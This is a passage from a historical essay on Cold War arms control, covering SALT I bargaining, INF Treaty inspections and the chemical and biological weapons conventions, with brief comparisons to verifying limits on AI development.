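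To reach that ceiling, the Soviet Union had to scrap older missiles or submarines as it built new ones. How many it had to scrap depended on how many modern submarines it was assumed to have already. Kissinger's *Backchannel Message* to Smith of 21 May 1972 shows the two governments still disputing this starting count five days before the signing. The Soviet side said 48, and Kissinger wanted 41 to 43. The Soviet Union would have had to offset 14 new submarines with older weapons if the count started at 48, and 20 if it started at 42.

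The answer depended on how many half-built submarines to count, a question for intelligence analysts. Smith said few people understood the formula. After the summit he asked the White House for a paper stating exactly what the two sides had agreed, and only the fifth draft made sense.

Still, no negotiator could have asked for much, because the United States had little of its own to give up in a freeze. *Special SALT BriefNotes*, a set of American briefing notes from May 1972, states that the United States was not planning more land-based missiles and did not expect its new submarine missiles until the 1980s. Smith claimed only that his delegation could have done "somewhat better", and he thought the difference hardly mattered militarily because American submarines were superior. But the unequal numbers made the signed agreement easy for its opponents in the Senate to attack.

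### The failure to ban multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. In 1970 the United States had tested MIRVs and was about to deploy them, while the Soviet Union had not begun testing. Smith urged Nixon to seek a ban, arguing that the Soviet Union would eventually build MIRVs too, and that Americans would then complain that their land-based missiles were in danger.

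The armed services were reluctant to give up the one offensive system they were building, in which they had a clear lead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a simple first agreement on large objects such as launchers and radars, because counting warheads would complicate verification and might prevent any agreement. Smith thought Nixon also worried that Congress would not accept limits on both missile defences and MIRVs.

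Congress was also pressing for a ban, however, and in the spring of 1970 Nixon authorised an offer. The Soviet delegation made a counter-offer:

| | American offer | Soviet counter-offer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | banned | allowed |
| Production | allowed | banned |
| Deployment | banned | banned |
| On-site inspection | required | refused |

Each proposal suited the country that made it. Another American delegate told WGBH that the American proposal would have let the United States legally stockpile thousands of MIRVs while the Soviet Union could not test one. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union catch up in testing. The United States could observe missile tests from a distance, but it could not have checked what Soviet factories were making without inspectors.

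The obvious compromise was to ban both testing and production. Only the test ban could be verified remotely, and the production ban would have ruled out deployment. The American delegation asked for permission to add a production ban to its offer, but Washington refused.

This is good evidence that the White House did not intend Moscow to accept its offer. Smith concluded the same from the "impossible conditions" attached to it. He named the demand for on-site inspection, which had blocked earlier talks and which Moscow would resist until the 1980s. He thought the offer had also required cuts in Soviet air defences.

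It is less clear whether Moscow wanted a ban. The American briefing notes treated the Soviet counter-offer as a rejection, and Smith agreed with Kissinger that Soviet negotiators had not pressed hard for a ban. The other delegate said senior Soviet officials had told him their government would have accepted a test ban, even with the United States ahead. This account is second-hand, and officials in Moscow may have disagreed among themselves. Offering a production ban would have been an easy way to find out. In 1971 Dobrynin asked Kissinger whether an agreement had to cover MIRVs, and Kissinger indicated that it did not. Smith called this the "death knell" for the ban.

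Some recent historians, discussed in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), see American policy in SALT as far more competitive than the usual account of a search for stability suggests. The MIRV decision fits their view, but if its aim was to stay ahead, it failed. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center working paper, argues that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs. In a memoir excerpted in *Time*, Kissinger wrote that the Soviet MIRV force later passed 1,000 missiles, a level his government had considered intolerable in 1974.

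The Interim Agreement had thus frozen the number of launchers while each launcher became more dangerous. A limit on AI that counted only large data centres could fail similarly, since developers can use better algorithms to get more capable models from the same chips.

### What Soviet diplomats did not know

The Soviet armed forces controlled information about the country's nuclear weapons and doctrine. At a 1994 conference, transcribed in Savranskaya and Welch's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, Dobrynin said that he and his colleagues at the foreign ministry had known nothing of their own country's nuclear doctrine and had learned what they knew about nuclear war from American sources. He said that Soviet negotiators never gave a figure for their own weapons, but waited for the Americans to offer one and then accepted or adjusted it.

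Smith saw the same thing from the American side. He had to get permission from Washington to tell the Soviet delegation how many missile submarines the Americans thought the Soviet Union had, and he understood that Soviet officers disliked their civilian colleagues hearing such details. Semyonov told Smith he had met none of the other Soviet delegates until a few days before the talks began. These recollections date from long afterwards, and Dobrynin admitted exaggerating a little, but the American and Soviet accounts agree.

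In 1969 the Soviet leadership set up a Politburo commission to coordinate its agencies. Known as the Big Five, it included the heads of the defence and foreign ministries and the KGB. A working group of officials, called "the Five", prepared positions for it. Savel'yev and Detinov, who took part in this system until 1991, describe it in *The Big Five* (1995). CNA (2024), an American research organisation, still treats the system as a useful point of reference for how Russian agencies might prepare for arms talks.

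The secret channel therefore involved more of the government in Moscow than in Washington. Moscow kept Semyonov's delegation uninformed, as the White House did Smith's, but Kissinger bargained largely alone, whereas the wider Soviet government reviewed the text. Dobrynin told him in May 1971 that, for the first time in his nine years as ambassador, "the whole govt. has worked on each sentence".

### The price of consent in Washington

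Nixon still needed Congress to approve both agreements. Laird told Congress that his support depended on money for new weapons, including the Trident missile submarine and the B-1 bomber. Smith regarded this as normal and thought the Defense Department accepted arms control partly because it helped to justify new programmes.

A side payment of this kind can make an agreement harder for the other side to accept. In February 1972, according to a State Department *Editorial Note*, Dobrynin told Kissinger that the new American submarine programme made an agreement very difficult. He said people in Moscow would ask whether the freeze was only a way to stop Soviet construction while the United States prepared to build. The programme made more agreements acceptable in Washington, but it also gave the Soviet military an argument for accepting fewer.

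The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in August 1972. The Interim Agreement, which set unequal limits for the two sides, was more contentious. William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation, testified that the agreements seemed to encourage the most threatening improvements in Soviet forces (statement reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022). Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator whom many colleagues followed on arms control, proposed an amendment requesting that any future treaty not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

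Nixon accepted a version of it. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, told Smith that this was necessary to win Jackson's vote for Trident. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the delegation, wrote in his memoir that Nixon also privately promised Jackson, in the White House Rose Garden, to replace the SALT team. *Cleaning House* (2010), a blog post, quotes the passage. Garthoff was not a neutral witness, because he lost his post in the purge, but what happened next fits his account.

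Smith had headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency while leading the negotiations, but after he left, his successor as negotiator did not head the agency. It faced a 30 percent budget cut, according to a 1973 newspaper column in the Congressional Record. The career of Royal Allison, the general who had represented the Joint Chiefs in the talks, ended after Jackson accused him of giving Smith bad military advice. According to the Defense Department's history, Jackson was allowed to pick his replacement. Smith thought that any general ordered to work on arms control would remember what had happened to Allison.

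### What bypassing the agencies gained and lost

The channel broke a deadlock in about four months and kept a missile-defence treaty from going ahead without a freeze on offensive missiles. The official process had its own failures. Smith's delegation had offered to let each side defend its capital, and Moscow accepted, but Washington then spent months trying to withdraw the offer. The delegation next had to propose four defence sites for the United States and one for the Soviet Union, partly to keep Jackson's support, although none of the delegates thought the Soviet side would agree.

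The secrecy also did less to overcome military resistance than Nixon's methods might suggest. Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was enthusiastic when he heard about the May 1971 deal, because Nixon had refused an agreement on defences alone. The deal left MIRVs untouched, and the administration soon asked Congress to pay for Trident. Nixon had bypassed the armed services in the talks but given them most of what they wanted. He overrode the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency instead, which was the agency most committed to arms control and had the least power to stop him.

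Kissinger could not ask Smith's experts about the submarine formula or the May announcement without revealing the back channel, so he lost the advice of people who could have corrected the text before it was final.

Dobrynin thought back channels were useful mainly for explaining a proposal in advance and for working on problems without publicity. Jimmy Carter's administration decided in 1977 to do without one, and Soviet leaders harshly rejected its first proposal for deep cuts in missiles. Dobrynin believed a private channel would have helped. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, doubted it, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance pointed out that he had explained the proposal to Dobrynin before going to Moscow.

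A channel used in Dobrynin's way would not need to be secret from the rest of the government. When Rogers learned of the deal in May 1971, he told Nixon's chief of staff that he did not need to be involved in such talks but had to be informed about them.

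## The INF Treaty and on-site inspection, 1981–1988

SALT I limited the long-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union could fire at each other, but not those that could reach only Europe or Asia. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying a new shorter-range missile, the SS-20, which could carry three warheads 5,000 kilometres from a mobile launcher. According to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, a Communist Party defence official later said that the defence minister and a few party secretaries had approved the missile among themselves, under pressure from the factories and design bureaus.

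NATO responded in December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision. From 1983 the United States would station 572 missiles in Western Europe (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles). Meanwhile it would offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The talks eventually produced the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished these missiles on both sides and let the two countries inspect each other's bases.

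### The zero option

Ronald Reagan announced the American position on 18 November 1981. Under the "zero option", the United States would cancel its deployments if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this kind. Moscow would give up hundreds of missiles already in service in return for an American promise not to deploy new ones. Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, thought it absurd to expect Moscow to agree.

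The proposal came mainly from Richard Perle, the Pentagon's chief expert on arms control. There is only circumstantial evidence that he expected a refusal. He had a reputation for pressing approaches the Kremlin would not accept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Flawed, Former Pentagon Aides Say*. After the two leaders signed the treaty, he and a former colleague published article-by-article objections to it, and some of their proposed changes would have required renegotiation. Savranskaya and Blanton cite Mikhail Gorbachev's spokesman, Andrei Grachev, who thought the American drafters had seen almost no chance of success.

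But other officials had different motives. Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation, later said his first decision was to draft a complete zero-option treaty before the talks began. From March 1983 the United States also offered to accept any equal number of warheads between zero and 572, so it was not holding out for zero alone. Reagan seems to have wanted the missiles gone.

### The walk in the woods

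On 16 July 1982, Nitze and the chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the mountains near Geneva and worked out a compromise that neither government had authorised. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The Soviet launchers would carry SS-20s with 225 warheads in total, and the American launchers would carry 300 single-warhead cruise missiles. The United States would give up the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and the Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20 launchers in Asia at 90.

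In Washington, Perle and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected that the Soviet Union would keep fast ballistic missiles while the United States kept only slow ones. Reagan agreed with them. In September Kvitsinsky reported that Moscow had rejected the package too. Nitze had the expertise that Henry Kissinger lacked in 1971 but did not have Kissinger's authority from the president.

For the next year Moscow insisted on keeping enough SS-20s to match the British and French nuclear forces while the United States deployed nothing. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. Over the following year the Soviet Union began work on more than ten new SS-20 bases, the most in any year since 1977, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988).

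### Reykjavik

The talks resumed on 12 March 1985, the day after Gorbachev became Soviet leader. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages by the end of the century. The Soviet General Staff, under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had drafted the plan and thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse it. Gorbachev took it seriously, and Grachev says that by adopting the generals' own plan, he trapped them into supporting deep cuts.

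Reagan took it seriously too, though most of his government and nearly all the allies did not. Secretary of State George Shultz told his department's arms control officials that the president "thinks it's a hell of a good idea". But Reagan's formal reply dealt only with intermediate-range missiles.

The two leaders met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in principle to halve their long-range weapons and to keep only 100 intermediate-range warheads each, none in Europe. Gorbachev stopped asking for compensation for the British and French forces. By the second afternoon the two men were discussing the elimination of all ballistic missiles, and then of all nuclear weapons, within ten years.

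Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine its Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to the laboratory for those ten years. SDI was Reagan's programme, begun in 1983, to develop missile defences, some of them based in space. Gorbachev feared it could lead to weapons for a first strike from orbit. Reagan saw it as protection in case someone cheated or built missiles later, and he refused. His directive after the summit, the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, describes the focus of the Soviet package as "killing the US Strategic Defense Initiative". Because Gorbachev had presented his proposals as a single package, the nearly complete deal on intermediate-range missiles failed as well.

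### Untying the package

In early February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow and said that the package would fail. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum recommending a separate INF agreement. The National Security Archive (2019), which published the memorandum, notes that Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics. Conservatives were strong in Washington, the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and his term was running out. If Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons before Reagan left office, he had to get negotiations moving with an offer Reagan could accept. Moscow was also about to resume nuclear testing, and a bold offer would limit the damage this did in Europe.

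Yakovlev was in effect estimating the American win-set and advising Gorbachev to fit his offer to it. The Politburo approved the next day, and everyone present spoke in favour, including the defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov. Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February. Washington had reason for some caution, because by the American agency's count Moscow had linked or unlinked INF and other subjects at least three times before.

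### Gorbachev and his generals

The Soviet armed forces stood to gain from a treaty because it would remove the Pershing II, which Gorbachev called "a gun pressed to our temple". But they resisted a later concession on the SS-23, or Oka, a missile they had just deployed. They had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the 500 at which the treaty's limits would begin.

Shultz came to Moscow in April 1987 and insisted on including the SS-23. If the Soviet Union kept it, he said, the United States would have to deploy something similar in Europe. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed in principle on 13 April, and Gorbachev confirmed the concession the next day. Akhromeyev normally attended such meetings, but this time Gorbachev invited him only after the subject had changed. The next day's newspapers gave the impression that Akhromeyev had been there throughout. On 16 April Gorbachev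 told the Politburo that the talks with Shultz had been "good but empty", without mentioning the concession, which he announced to them only in July.

Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". On 28 May a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with Dmitry Yazov, a more loyal and less ambitious general.

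Gorbachev had made the SS-23 concession six weeks before the change of minister, but the change removed the senior opponent best placed to reverse it. Officers kept trying to reopen the question until about a week before the December summit. According to Akhromeyev's memoirs, the leadership threatened critics with party discipline. Whereas Nixon had secured military consent to SALT I by agreeing to new weapons, Gorbachev offered the generals nothing similar and relied on exclusion, dismissal and threats.

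The generals' case was also weaker than it looked. According to Soviet papers from October 1987, a modified Oka could reach up to 600 kilometres, and their drafters advised against telling the Americans. Shultz had therefore been right to want the Oka in the treaty. The Soviet Union gave up 239 modern missiles by including it.

Reagan faced resistance too, though less of it. Weinberger wanted to keep some intermediate-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads, and Reagan overruled him. The Pentagon suggested shortening the range of the Pershing IIs and giving them to West Germany, which already had 72 older Pershings with American warheads. Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed the German missiles as an obstacle on 26 August by promising to scrap them once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. Reagan later wrote that he had privately pleaded with Kohl to do it.

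### The American retreat on inspection

American negotiators presented their verification demands on 12 March 1987. They wanted inspectors to watch the missiles' destruction and to live permanently outside the plants that made them. They also wanted short-notice visits to "suspect sites", meaning any place in either country where missiles might be hidden. American governments had long made such demands, and Moscow had usually refused them.

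This time Moscow accepted. In late March it announced its own proposals for inspections at any time and place, and in April Gorbachev offered Shultz more access than the United States was ready to grant in return. The National Security Archive says the Americans were surprised.

By August, Soviet diplomats were pressing for access to sites that Western governments wanted to keep closed. Reagan's national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, admitted that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories was dividing the intelligence agencies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987). One plan would have allowed searches at two hours' notice and stationed six teams of 100 inspectors in each country.

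Later that month Reagan approved a much narrower plan. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy had objected to surprise inspections anywhere visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology, according to *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Los Angeles Times. Britain and West Germany did not want Soviet inspectors near their own sensitive bases.

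The companies' role is less clear. The officials who spoke to the Post named no contractor, but according to the American arms control agency's history, the government considered Soviet access to "privately owned property" as well as to sensitive facilities. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* illustrates one specific fear about factories by repeating a defector's story that Soviet visitors to American aircraft plants had worn adhesive soles to collect metal filings, which revealed the alloys in use.

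The State Department denied that it had softened its position. Its spokeswoman pointed out that in July Gorbachev had agreed to give up all these missiles worldwide, instead of keeping 100 warheads. Any SS-20 would then be a violation, just as any national uranium mine would have been under the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported that the factories would also close, so inspectors would not need to watch them.

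That argument is sound, but the officials who spoke to the Post called it the secondary reason for the change. The total ban reduced the access needed to catch cheating, so Washington could scale back its inspection demands without abandoning verification. The trade-off between transparency and security had always applied to the United States too, but it had been easy to overlook while Moscow was refusing inspections.

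The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988) reproduces a speech Nitze gave a week after the signing. He admitted that only inspection anywhere, with no right of refusal, could offer any hope of guaranteeing that the Soviet Union had hidden no missiles, and said it was not in American interests to give Soviet inspectors that right. But he argued that hidden missiles would soon be of little military use, because Moscow could not test them, train crews or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. He added that in the chemical weapons talks, Moscow had just accepted challenge inspections in principle.

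### Votkinsk and Utah

Factory monitoring, which Washington had dropped in August, returned in the autumn for a technical reason. In October Soviet negotiators disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union assembled SS-25s at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where it had also assembled SS-20s. Someone looking only at the outside of a stage could not be sure which missile it belonged to.

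The American agency says Moscow then proposed that Americans monitor Votkinsk permanently, and that Washington agreed to open a plant in return. A senior American official gave a less friendly account in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987). He said Soviet negotiators had thought the Americans were bluffing about opening their own plants, and that they gave in during the last minutes of a November session. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same bargain.

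### How the inspections worked

The two governments began by exchanging data on the numbers and locations of their missiles and launchers as of 1 November 1987, along with technical details, photographs and site diagrams. Soviet officials handed over their figures in four instalments, the last of them six days before the signing.

The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave each side 90 days to check the lists through baseline inspections, which began on 1 July. The inspections covered 126 Soviet sites and 26 American and West European ones, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Other countries had to consent to inspections on their territory, so the United States signed a separate agreement with the five allies that hosted its missiles.

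Inspectors next watched crews blow up or burn the ballistic missiles and cut the cruise missiles apart. Crews could also launch up to 100 intermediate-range missiles in the first six months, but could not collect flight data, which might have helped maintain a secret force. The shorter-range missiles had to be destroyed within 18 months and the rest within three years. Inspectors then made a close-out visit to each site to confirm that nothing remained.

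Each side could also return to listed sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first, falling to 15 and then 10. The inspectors named the site only after they had reached the country. Soviet negotiators originally wanted inspectors only to count the missiles they were shown, but the final rules let them look inside any building or container on the site that was large enough to hold a missile, a missile stage or a launcher. They had no right to visit unlisted sites.

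These inspections burdened companies. General Dynamics learned of an inspection at its San Diego plant only four hours before it started, and had to provide meals, beds, guides and security. About 100 people took part in each inspection, including officials from both governments and company staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*.

Permanent monitoring started on 2 July 1988 at Votkinsk and at the Hercules company's Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Each side could station 30 resident inspectors at the other's plant. At Votkinsk, the Americans could image the inside of every missile canister that left and open eight a year to measure the stages. Up to six times a year, the United States could also ask the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs of SS-25s already in service and bring the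 missiles out for satellites to check.

Hercules had stopped making Pershing motors in June 1987, but it still made other missile stages. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company trained all its employees and senior managers in the treaty and in security precautions before the Soviet inspectors arrived. Ordinary security work like this, along with strict limits on where inspectors could go, made permanent monitoring tolerable to a private manufacturer.

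Two recent studies use this system as a model for AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the two governments accepted inspection of intermediate-range missiles before inspection of long-range ones, and suggests that states start with a limited system for AI chips too. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, see a weakness in the comparison because an inspector at Votkinsk looked for a known object of a known size, whereas one visiting a data centre would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous.

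### The Senate and the end of the treaty

Some American officials never trusted the Soviet figures. In early 1988 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that the Soviet Union had more SS-20s than the 650 or so it had declared. Anonymous sources in a newspaper article that the CIA kept on file said that Carlucci, by then defence secretary, asked him to lower his estimate. The higher estimate was uncertain and might have defeated the treaty even if it was wrong, but if it was right, Moscow could secretly keep a force of missiles.

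Several senators wanted to delay the destruction of the missiles until NATO and the Soviet bloc had balanced their conventional forces. In May, Senate leaders held up the debate until the United States and the Soviet Union had settled some disputes about inspection procedures. The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May by 93 votes to 5. Reagan's long record of hostility to the Soviet Union made it hard for conservatives to accuse him of weakness.

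The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) records that the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided, but the ban on the missiles remained.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that broke the treaty. Russia denied it and made its own accusations. China, which had never joined the treaty, had meanwhile built many missiles in the banned range, and some American officials thought the treaty no longer served their country. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty expired on 2 August 2019.

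The inspections would probably not have caught the new missile even if they had continued, because they covered only listed sites and Votkinsk. American intelligence found it by other means, but five years of complaints did not persuade Russia to give it up.

### Did the leaders make the difference?

The American agency's history attributes the result mainly to NATO's deployments and the allies' persistence in carrying them out. The deployments gave the United States something to trade. In 1981 it was offering to give up missiles it had not deployed, but by 1987 it had Pershing IIs in place that Soviet generals badly wanted removed. At first, though, the Soviets responded to the deployments by walking out of the talks and building more SS-20 bases. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, thought Reagan's belligerence had produced the opposite of its intended effect. Soviet policy shifted only after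 a change of leadership.

Soviet economic strain explains less of Gorbachev's willingness to make concessions. He believed the arms race was ruining the economy, and his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in January 1986 that the country needed to be free of the burden to revive. But the economy was also weak under Gorbachev's predecessors, who did not make these concessions. Scrapping missiles already paid for saved little, and even destroying the Oka was expensive. The strain gave Gorbachev a reason to want to end the arms race, but it did not require him to accept unequal cuts or foreign inspectors.

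Scientists had some influence on the decision to separate the issues. Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev told Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work, which made it less frightening. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had recently released from exile, called publicly for quick progress even if that meant a separate INF agreement. One historian credits his speech with breaking the deadlock. Savranskaya and Blanton disagree, because in internal documents other people play the main part in the decision. Yakovlev's memorandum did not rely on the case against SDI.

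The two leaders account for the timing and the terms better than any of these other factors. Gorbachev gave up the SS-23 over the objections of his defence minister and his chief of staff, and Reagan held to the goal of abolition despite opposition from most of his advisers. But Soviet military planners had already concluded in the 1970s that their armies could not win a nuclear war in Europe. Official doctrine called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but the planners found that troops on a radioactive battlefield could not manage even 50 and that most would die. Had the planners not reached that conclusion, Gorbachev might have met far more resistance to giving up the SS-20.

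Gorbachev wanted the INF Treaty partly to open the way to deep cuts in long-range weapons while Reagan was still president. The two men never resolved their disagreement over missile defence, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty was not signed until 1991.

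## The biological and chemical weapons conventions and their industries

Bans on biological and chemical weapons reach much further into ordinary business than the INF Treaty, under which inspectors visited a few missile plants whose main customer was a government. Equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and some ingredients of poison gas also go into inks and plastics. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States ended talks on adding them, after its drug companies had objected to routine visits. American chemical manufacturers urged the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, under which inspectors make about 240 visits to commercial plants in a normal year.

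### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its biological research to defences such as vaccines. He asked for nothing in return and needed no vote in the Senate. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He kept the country's chemical weapons, promising only not to use them first.

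Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review that spring. Congress had been asking awkward questions since March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. Henry Kissinger ordered the study in May, and the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA, the arms control agency and Nixon's science advisers took part. The case against biological weapons was mostly military. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, the weather can ruin an attack, and nobody had used germs in war enough to predict the results. Nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. The United States also had little to gain from perfecting a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

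The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive biological programme. They argued that the country might need to answer a biological attack in kind, and that ending the programme would expose it to a technical surprise. The second concern was reasonable, since nobody in Washington knew what Soviet laboratories were doing. But Laird, their civilian superior, disagreed, and the services had hardly included germs in their war plans, so none of them would lose a task it cared about. Nixon also let them keep what they valued more: the chemical stockpile, and the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that if anyone used germs on the United States, it would reply with nuclear weapons.

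### A ban without inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971, and the treaty opened for signature in April 1972. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) explains that this rule depends on intent. A laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

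The Biological Weapons Convention has no means of verifying compliance. A government that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Western governments accepted this partly because they had already given up the weapons, which made any Soviet promise look like a gain. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States had little temptation to cheat, but it had no evidence that the same was true of the Soviet Union.

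Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders expanded their programme under cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation for making medicines. The civilian and military branches came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale from scientists who began defecting in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the work at Sverdlovsk had been offensive. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the Soviet case in faulting the convention for relying too heavily on what governments report about themselves.

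One of the defectors was Ken Alibek, former first deputy chief of the programme's civilian branch, according to the witness list in the US House of Representatives' *Russia, Iraq, and Other Potential Sources of Anthrax* (2001). He wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation. If he was typical, inspections might have helped both by exposing the Soviet programme and by showing Soviet officials that the American one had ended.

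### The chemical manufacturers join the talks

The talks on chemical weapons lasted until 1992. They became more urgent in the 1980s, when Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients and equipment from Western companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, had begun advising US negotiators around the end of the 1970s, and by the late 1980s companies from several countries were meeting diplomats in Geneva. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, industry representatives publicly supported a treaty and offered to help governments write it.

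The companies had no important business in poison gas to protect, and they disliked being associated with it. They also expected some regulation whatever happened in Geneva. A treaty gave them a chance to shape the rules and to bind their foreign competitors to the same ones.

From 1988 governments held trial inspections at working chemical plants, and Britain also practised on military sites. The trials tested how many inspectors a visit needed and how long it should last. Inspectors tried to work out from a plant's records whether any material was missing, and to take samples that would reveal a banned chemical without revealing a commercial recipe. Managers tried covering secret equipment to see whether they could still convince the inspectors that nothing illegal was going on. The results were mostly encouraging, though companies found they had to decide in advance what to hide. Hosting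 a trial also gave managers a much better idea of what the industry was agreeing to.

The American government proposed more intrusive inspections than it was later willing to accept. In 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty that allowed short-notice inspections almost anywhere. Washington later retreated from a similar demand in the INF talks. It retreated again in 1991, when Bush was president, largely to protect secret military programmes, and American negotiators asked for more control over what inspectors could see.

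### How the inspections protect secrets

The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which now has 193 member states. Its inspectors spend most of their time on four groups of chemicals, three of them listed in schedules:

| Group | Example | Civilian use | Routine inspection of a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin, mustard gas | almost none | at the few sites allowed to make small amounts |
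| Schedule 2 | thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | inks and dyes | 48 hours' notice, up to 96 hours on site |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene, a gas used in the First World War | plastics | 120 hours' notice, up to 24 hours on site |
| Other organic chemicals | a very large number of products | many | 120 hours' notice, up to 24 hours on site |

No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Companies that handle chemicals on the other schedules above certain amounts must declare their plants, and inspectors check whether the declarations are accurate and whether a plant is making any Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors do not need to know who a company's customers are or how it gets a better yield than its competitors. For Schedule 2 plants, the OPCW and the host government usually agree in advance which areas and records inspectors will need.

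Declarations are useful because chemical plants are hard to mistake for something else. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley 2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley explained that companies make the key ingredients at a limited number of sites, which need special equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials. If inspectors or spies found an undeclared site of this kind, that alone would be suspicious. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had relied on a similar "red light" warning for uranium mines.

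The treaty provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member can request one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused government cannot refuse. The inspectors may arrive in the country 12 hours after its government learns of the request. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. But the accused government can keep the inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, so it may have five days' warning in all. During that wait, the inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site.

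Inside the site, the government and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors will see, under rules known as managed access. Staff may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can insist that the inspectors' instruments report only whether a listed chemical is present. If a site has many similar rooms, inspectors may choose some of them at random. If two of 20 rooms contain banned work and inspectors choose ten, they have a 76 percent chance of entering at least one of the two, while the owner keeps the other ten rooms closed. A government that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying, for example by letting a single inspector look under a cover.

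Managed access eases the trade-off between transparency and security by letting inspectors check compliance without learning most of a site's secrets. Inspectors could use similar methods to protect AI developers' models, but only if they had a test for compliance as specific as a test for sarin.

### Why companies wanted their country to join

The treaty also gave companies a reason to want their government to join. Members may not supply Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them. Before exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member, they must obtain a written assurance about how the buyer will use the chemicals.

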